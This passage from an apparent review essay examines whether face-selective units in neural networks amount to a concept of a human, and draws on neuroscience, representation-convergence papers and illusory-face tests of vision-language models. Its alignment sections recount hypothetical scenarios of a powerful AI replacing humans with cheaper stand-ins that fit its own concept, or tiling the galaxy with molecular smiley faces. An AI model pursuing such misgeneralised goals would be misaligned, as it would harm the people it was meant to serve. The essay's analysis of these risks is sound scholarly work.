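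One suggested explanation is that full scenes may play a crucial role. That could be right, but removing the background also removes any bystanders, so the experiment may partly be another test of face deprivation. Adding the bystanders back as cut-outs, without the scene, would help separate the two explanations.

Marvi and colleagues searched several networks trained on ImageNet, some with labels and some without. The trained networks had components for faces, scenes, words and various animals, and neither the network design nor the type of training made a notable difference. The researchers judged by eye that these components mostly reflected visual similarity. They give no figure for how well the networks' face component matches the brain's.

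The untrained network had components for low-level features only. Baek's localiser identified hundreds of units in similar networks as face units, but they made up just 0.58% of a layer, far too few to dominate its responses or make faces a major category for the network.

For the match with the brain as a whole, Marvi and colleagues devised a measure called sparse component alignment. It has three steps:

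1. For each pair of pictures, the program checks whether both have their highest value on the same component. It records a 1 if they do and a 0 if they don't.
2. It repeats the factorisation 50 times, since the results vary from run to run, and averages the records.
3. It does this for the brain and for the network, then correlates the two sets of averages.

The correlation was 0.187 for the underside of the visual cortex, 0.047 for a pathway on the side of the brain and 0.058 for one along the top. An older measure, which compares whole patterns of activity, gave 0.347, 0.222 and 0.199 for the same three pathways. The new measure separates the pathways more sharply and supports the idea that networks group pictures somewhat as the underside of the cortex does. But a correlation of 0.187 is still low, so most of what determines how the brain groups pictures is missing from the network, or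 at least from this comparison.

The pathway on the side of the brain also had components for people, but they responded to groups interacting and to hand actions. None of its five most consistent components was a face component. The brain evidently responds to more about people than their faces. Image-trained networks resemble this pathway much less.

### Meaning or appearance

NMF gives the few largest components, so it doesn't show how many smaller categories also get selective processing. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex and deep neural networks*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) studied this using fMRI recordings of three people who saw pictures from hundreds of object categories. They derived features common to the three brains and scored each category by how much it relied on a few selective features rather than many general ones.

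Faces, bodies and scenes scored high even when compared with many other categories. Some of those other categories also scored high, including some that nobody had known about. Selective processing therefore seems to be common across object categories, with faces among the strongest cases.

Van Dyck and Dobs ranked the categories in the same way for deep networks, and the rankings matched the brain's only moderately. They then tried to predict the scores from properties people use to judge how similar objects are. A few properties, mostly related to meaning, explained the brain's scores. Explaining the networks' scores took more properties, most of them related to appearance. They conclude that the brain prioritizes categories that matter in life, whereas networks prioritize categories that look distinctive.

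The sample of three participants is small, and meaning and appearance can't be sharply separated (animals, for example, usually have fur or legs). Still, both predictions used the same properties, so the contrast is hard to dismiss. It also fits the dominance of visual similarity that Marvi and colleagues noticed. A brain and a network could both single out faces for different reasons, the brain because faces matter and the network because they look unlike most other things.

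### Features that separate networks share

If faces are a natural category in images, networks trained independently should all develop features for them. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for shared features in eight networks. Five analyse images and had learned from object labels, from text or from images alone. The other three generate images.

"Rosetta Neurons: Mining the Common Units in a Model Zoo" used a generator to produce 1,600 pictures and ran them through the analysing networks. It compared every channel in the generator with every channel in the other networks, measuring how closely the locations of their responses matched in each picture. It kept a pair only if each channel was among the other's five closest matches. Channels that had a match in every network were called "Rosetta Neurons", and similar ones were grouped together. There were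 usually about 50 groups for a given set of pictures.

The paper mentions "face" as an example of a concept that several units may share, but it doesn't count face features or rank them against others. In its most telling example, which uses pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, the networks shared features for the fish and for a person's head, hand and shirt. People photograph tench when they have just caught one, so the angler is in the picture.

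Matching by correlation can also mislead. In one picture of a dog, two networks responded where the tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in much larger networks. The number of shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion that are shared falls to about 40% of its earlier value. Untrained networks had hardly any, which rules out the matching procedure as the main source of the shared neurons.

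To explain the trend, they propose that features compete for neurons. The features that most reduce a network's errors each get their own neuron, and the rest share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. They don't apply this to faces. If they are right, though, different networks should each develop a face neuron whenever faces are frequent and useful in their training images, and nothing else about faces would be needed to explain it.

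In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder to find shared features directly. A sparse autoencoder converts a network's responses into a short list of active features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the responses from that list. Their version uses one dictionary of 6,144 features for three networks. It converts one network's responses into a list of features and is trained to rebuild the responses of all three networks from that list.

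To check whether a feature is really common to the three, they count how often it is active in each and calculate an entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) ÷ log 3

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three networks' shares of the total. A feature that is active equally often in all three networks scores 1, one active in only one network scores 0, and one split evenly between two scores log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 0.63. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, and a second cluster scored around 0.6. A high score doesn't show that a feature is active for the same pictures in each network, but the 100 or so most important features were active in all three at once 50–80% of the time.

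The published examples include features for faces in crowds, a dog's face without the eyes, and the faces of animals in a group, but none for a single human face. This absence means little because the researchers picked the examples from a long list. Still, the examples support the suspicion that many "face" features in ImageNet networks also respond to animals.

The training also rewards features that work for every network, which will tend to make networks look alike. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each network, only 23% to 38% of the shared features had a close match in that network's own dictionary.

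### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. If so, faces could be a category that any sufficiently capable learner finds.

The main measure takes the ten pictures that each of two networks represents as most similar to a given picture, and calculates what fraction of the two lists overlaps. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations to one another. Better language models, when given captions of the pictures shown to the vision networks, also had representations more similar to those of the vision networks.

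*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pictures, which removed any true relationship, and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still agreed about which pictures were neighbours, but not about how far away those neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also stresses this distinction.

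Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even the agreement about neighbours. Huh and colleagues had compared vision and language on only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. In a set that small, a picture's nearest neighbour may be only vaguely similar to it. On those pairs, Koepke and colleagues found that a vision network and a language model shared between one and two of every ten neighbours (an overlap of 0.135). With 15 million pairs to choose from, the overlap fell to 0.008. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details within a category differently. They also cite Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025), who found that alignment depends on how much information the two kinds of data share.

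Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for picking the best layers can itself remove a trend, so convergence in overall structure remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored higher than trained ones on one similarity measure, 0.864 against 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is inflated, so the comparison may exaggerate how alike untrained models are, but it still shows that a high raw score is weak evidence of convergence.

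None of these papers reports a result for faces. If Koepke and colleagues are right, networks share roughly the level of detail needed to tell whether a picture shows a person. That would be enough for a common face category, but not for the same faces to be represented as similar across networks.

### Photographs that people took

Nearly all these networks learned from pictures that people chose to take. In *Rosetta Neurons*, six of the seven networks other than the cat and horse generators had trained on ImageNet, so their common features may reflect the photographs they were trained on. Human interests affect what even a network trained without labels learns, because they influence what people photograph. ImageNet includes tench, for example, because people are interested in fishing.

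Animals give a rough idea of how strong this influence is. Khosla and colleagues found no animal component in the human brain, although their photographs included many animals. Marvi and colleagues found components for several animals in ImageNet networks, some of which were shown the same photographs. ImageNet's many dog breeds are the obvious explanation. If the networks' animal components result from the contents of the training set, their face component could too.

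Ecoset only partly avoids the problem. Its categories were chosen by how common and concrete their names are, so they reflect what people like to talk about, and the dataset still consists of photographs.

Carers also fill a baby's view with faces, which makes networks trained on photographs more realistic as models of a baby. In both cases, though, the people who supply the images are interested in people, and their interest influences what the network or baby learns.

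The nine-category test that Khosla and colleagues ran on the brain suggests a better experiment. Researchers could build a training set in which faces are no more frequent, larger or more central than clocks or trucks, train a network on it without labels, and apply NMF. If faces still got a component and clocks didn't, the cause would probably be how faces look. If the face component disappeared, it probably came from how often people photograph faces and how large and central they make them in the frame.

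## Whether detecting faces amounts to having a concept of a human

A network that detected faces after training on such a balanced set of photographs might still have no concept of a human being. A face unit responds to a visual pattern. Someone who knows what a human being is can also recognise one from behind or by voice, and expects humans to want things and feel pain. Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, asks whether our concept of a human being exists anywhere in an AI system's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to model the world.

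The answer matters to people who worry about the goals of future AI systems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, imagines a powerful system that aims to keep humans around but has a different concept of "humans" from ours. It could replace us with something that fits its concept and takes fewer resources to maintain, but that we would not call human. Wentworth puts the chance that AI concepts will be that alien at about 10–20%.

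### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's relative optimism rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners in the same world tend to find the same high-level concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) explains the physical reasoning with balls bouncing in a sealed box. Tiny uncertainties about their positions and speeds grow until nobody can predict where any one ball is. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, and an observer outside needs only those three numbers. Wentworth expects that for most physical systems, a short summary similarly contains everything about the system that matters far away.

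The hypothesis also says that everyday human concepts, such as "tree" or "car", are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth applies this to people in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. A learner with limited computing power can't track every detail, so to predict the world well it has to use summaries that keep what matters at a distance.
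2. Some summaries keep all of that information, more or less whatever distant thing one wants to predict. A wide range of good predictors will learn these "natural abstractions".
3. "Human" is such a summary, because it holds everything about one human that is relevant to other humans far away.
4. A wide range of good predictors will therefore learn the concept "human".

Wentworth supports the second premise by pointing out that many networks trained without labels have a single neuron, channel or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth gives no such evidence for the third premise, but finds it "pretty obvious" that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree".

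Wentworth's posts do not cite face units, but one could try to use them to fill this gap. Networks with different designs and training develop face units without being designed to, so perhaps they have all learned our concept of a person. This argument also assumes that a unit that responds to faces represents the people who have them. A unit that detects mammal heads would pass most face localisers, even though it is no more specific to humans than to dogs.

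### Reasons to expect a shared concept, and reasons not to

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has argued that an AI's concepts will be utterly alien. In a reply to Wentworth's 2024 post, he says more specifically that they may match ours fairly well for purely predictive matters, such as electrons. He expects a worse match for concepts that guide action, and the worst for concepts that depend on the thinker's own inner workings, such as "easy to understand".

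Part of having a concept of a human is being able to predict observable facts, such as where people will walk or what they will eat. But people also understand one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and an AI does not have to work that way.

In *Unnatural Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that who counts as a "person" depends partly on what we value. We call a poison that destroys one kidney dangerous and one that destroys most of the brain fatal, even if a hospital can keep the body breathing. Both poisons destroy an organ, and we draw the line between them because we care more about brains, not because prediction alone requires it. Whether a patient with severe brain damage is still a person is a moral question of the same kind, and no experiment can answer it until people agree on which facts matter.

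Wentworth's third premise is therefore most plausible when "human" names a kind of animal. A learner could agree with us about every ordinary case and still have no basis for judging the borderline cases as we do.

Other critics stress what the learner is given. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first had a concept of "blue", its camera would be the reason. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect in practice, when their network trained on greyscale images lost its selectivity for food.

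*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes a more modest claim than Wentworth's, that learners may converge on a concept because they face similar data and pressures. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies for a comparable reason, since both have to move fast through water. Such agreement can fail when conditions change. An image classifier agrees with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make it label an apple as a toaster. When Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, fooling them required changes that people could recognise, such as a dark outline that makes a cloud look like a mountain. This suggests that a network's design affects how closely its visual concepts match ours. Most of the face units described so far come from networks trained on similar photographs, so they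 can't show whether the concept would persist under a larger change in conditions.

Progress towards a decisive test of the hypothesis has also been slow. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan formally proved several of its theoretical results but criticised the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. *The Plan*, a 2025 update, says that work over the previous two years went mostly into "natural latents", a mathematical treatment of such summaries.

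### Two arguments that do use faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses AI-generated faces to answer Yudkowsky's warning that human values are fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could ruin the result. Grace says that a face without a nose also looks wrong, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. If AI learns our values as well as it learns what faces look like, its errors may be small enough to be harmless.

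This is a reasonable point about how accurately a system can copy a pattern from its training data, but it isn't evidence about whether the system has a concept of a human, since a generator can draw noses well without any information about what noses are for.

The other argument began in 2001, when Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness from human faces, voices and body language, and that more advanced machines then take human happiness as their goal. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky objects that a system trained on photographs of smiles might also count molecular smiley faces as smiles, and then fill the galaxy with them.

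The objection rests on the fact that many different concepts can fit the same examples. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. A vast number of these would fit any training set that people could collect. Which one the system learns depends on how it generalises, and nothing guarantees that it generalises as we do.

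In a passage from *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky quotes, Hibbard says that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by a molecular smiley. Hibbard is surely right that it could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile. Yudkowsky argues that this ability doesn't settle which of them should count as a smile.

### Illusory faces

In pareidolia, people see a face in an object such as an electrical outlet but know that nobody is there. Mark Hamilton and colleagues (2024) built a collection of such pictures, FacesInThings, and found that face detectors respond to them far less often than people do. This comparison favors people, because the collection consists of pictures in which people had seen a face.

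*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) used 4,522 regions from the collection. Annotators labelled 1,114 of the faces as human-like and the other 3,408 as animals, cartoon characters, aliens or none of these. RetinaFace, a standard face detector, found a face in only 51 of the regions.

The researchers then gave six models the same five options: human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. Three were vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM), which answer in words. Two were versions of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. The sixth was ViT, a vision-only network, which assigned each picture to the category whose labelled examples the picture most resembled on average.

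For 400 of the faces that annotators had read as non-human, Chen and colleagues also made three controls that removed the face-like arrangement:

- a crop of the background from the same photograph
- the face region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled
- a plain patch of the region's average colour

If "human" answers depend on the arrangement, they should be less common on the controls. The table gives the percentage of "human" answers when the prompt described the first four options as kinds of face, such as "a human face".

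| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour | Real face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 93.0 |
| CLIP, smaller | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 | 70.6 |
| CLIP, larger | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | not tested |
| ViT | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | not tested |

Only LLaVA-1.5's answers depend on the face, although its result in the first column is similar to Qwen2-VL's. Shuffling the tiles lowered LLaVA's rate by 34 points and raised Qwen's by about 8. Qwen's answer was also "human" when it received no image. Its descriptions of 20 plain patches were all of a person, typically standing in a room with a white wall. Its "human" answers on empty pictures therefore come from the wording of the question.

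LLaVA is the more interesting case for the step from detecting faces to identifying humans, because it responds to the face-like arrangement. Across all the labelled regions, it answered "human" for 72% of the faces that people read as human-like, but also for 45% of those that people read as animals. Chen and colleagues conclude that several of these models treat a face as human by default.

They suspect that the models learned this from captions, where the word "face" usually refers to a person's. In CLIP's representation of text, "a face" lies closer to "a human face" than to "an animal face". ViT, which uses no words, rarely answered "human", which seems to support this explanation. But ViT gave that answer for only 16% of the faces that people read as human-like, so its low rate may reflect poor sorting of faces.

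Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, because the prompt defined "human" as "a human face", the answer describes how a picture looks and doesn't mean that a person is present. They also don't report the models' open-ended descriptions of the intact pictures. Asking the models whether those pictures contain a person would test the concept more directly.

### Why the wording changed the answers

When the prompt gave only the five category names, LLaVA answered "human" for 11% of the illusory faces. Describing the categories as kinds of face raised this to 59%. A third version added a warning that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. With this wording, LLaVA answered "human" for 96% of the illusory faces and for at least 99.5% of every kind of control.

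An illusory face has no clear category, so the wording of the question can determine how a model classifies it. If nearly every answer option is a kind of face, the question implies that the picture shows a face, and the model only has to choose which kind. A broader definition of "human" can justify more "human" answers for face-like objects, but not for a plain brown square.

CLIP's answers changed for a different reason. It compares a picture with one text per category and picks the closest, however poor the match. "None of the above" describes nothing visible, so CLIP put shuffled pictures in one of the face categories, usually "human". Chen and colleagues then used four texts per category, with concrete descriptions such as "household objects without a face" for "none of the above". The smaller CLIP's rate for shuffled pictures fell from 86% to 22%, below the 36% for intact ones.

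All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Chen and colleagues ran them on a laptop, so we can't infer much from the results about how often a leading model would make these mistakes. Size doesn't explain the pattern within the study, though, because SmolVLM is about as small as Qwen2-VL and clearly separated illusory faces from real ones.

The models' answers also don't show what their face units were doing. Gupta and Dobs addressed this more directly. Their network, trained both to identify people and to name objects, relied on face-like features when it classified face-like objects as faces. Some kinds of pareidolia don't require training on identities, since the face units in Janini and Cichy's self-supervised network also preferred face-like objects. Neither result shows that a network can detect a face-like pattern and also represent that no person is present.

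### What training with language changes

If captions link faces to humans, training with language should also affect the units inside a network. In *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the same images to produce both object labels and language embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. They used a localiser to compare this network with a purely visual ResNet-50.

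| Selective for | Visual network | With language |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Written words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

The figures are shares of the units in one late layer. Language training made all four kinds of unit more common but lowered their average selectivity. Lu and Wang found the same pattern in CLIP and interpret it as a shift from a few specialised units to a broader code that reflects meaning.

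With language, the share of face units grew about 3.5 times, less than the share of any other kind, so the growth was not specific to faces. The drop in average selectivity could mean that the original units became less selective or that many weakly selective ones joined them. Comparing only the most selective 2% of units in each network would help to tell these apart. Some of the change could also come from the extra training, unless the visual network received as much further training.

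A concept of a person ought to connect faces with bodies. Lu and Wang's localiser could not detect such a connection because it counted a unit only if it preferred one category to all the others, which excludes units that respond equally to faces and bodies. Van Dyck and Dobs found such mixed units in an object-trained network. Counting them before and after language training would show whether the training connects faces with bodies.

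### Units for particular people

CLIP also contains units that come closer to a concept than a face unit does. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported units that respond to photographs of a particular person, drawings of that person and the person's written name. A written name looks nothing like a face, so a preference for one visual pattern can't explain these responses.

The connection between names and pictures comes from the training data, where people had already paired them. It is therefore weak evidence that a learner would form such units without human help. Each unit also represents only one individual, so a network could have units for a hundred celebrities without representing what they have in common with one another and with a stranger.

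### What a concept of a human would need

People can have a concept of a human without normal face perception. People with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces but know what a person is. Those born blind learn about people through voices, touch and conversation. Arcaro's face-deprived monkeys lacked face patches, but this does not show that they could not tell a carer from a toy.

AlKhamissi and colleagues' Topo-Omni shows a similar separation. It could still recognise bodies after they suppressed its most selective face units, so the model must have other ways of recognising people.

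A simple test of whether a unit represents humans would be to show it people whose faces are hidden, such as people seen from behind or ImageNet's scuba divers, whose masks cover much of the face. The unit should respond to these images, and much less to dogs and electrical outlets. Mannequins would be a harder test because they have both a face and a body. A learner may need to see how mannequins and people behave over time to tell them apart.

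Photographs convey less about people's minds than about any other part of the concept "human". In Wentworth's account, that concept includes people's values in roughly the way that "tree" includes a branching pattern. One commenter on the 2024 post suggests that a good predictor might learn about minds too, because treating people as having goals makes them easier to predict than tracking everything inside them. Del Rivo asks what abstractions an AI system uses when it predicts what a person will do, and whether they amount to "some kind of weird model".

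A network trained on still photographs doesn't have to predict what anyone will do, so the natural abstraction hypothesis gives little reason to expect it to represent minds. The hypothesis may still explain a simpler result, mixed face-and-body units. In contrastive learning, the network has to give similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph, and one crop may show a person's face while another shows their hands. This favors features that connect the parts of a person, which could produce mixed units.

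Researchers could look for the full concept of a human in a model that processes sound and text as well as images. Their localiser would need to compare images of people from the front and from behind, human voices, and written descriptions of people with matched examples of animals and objects. If one group of units responded more strongly to the human examples in every medium, suppressing that group should also make the model worse at predicting what a person will do next.
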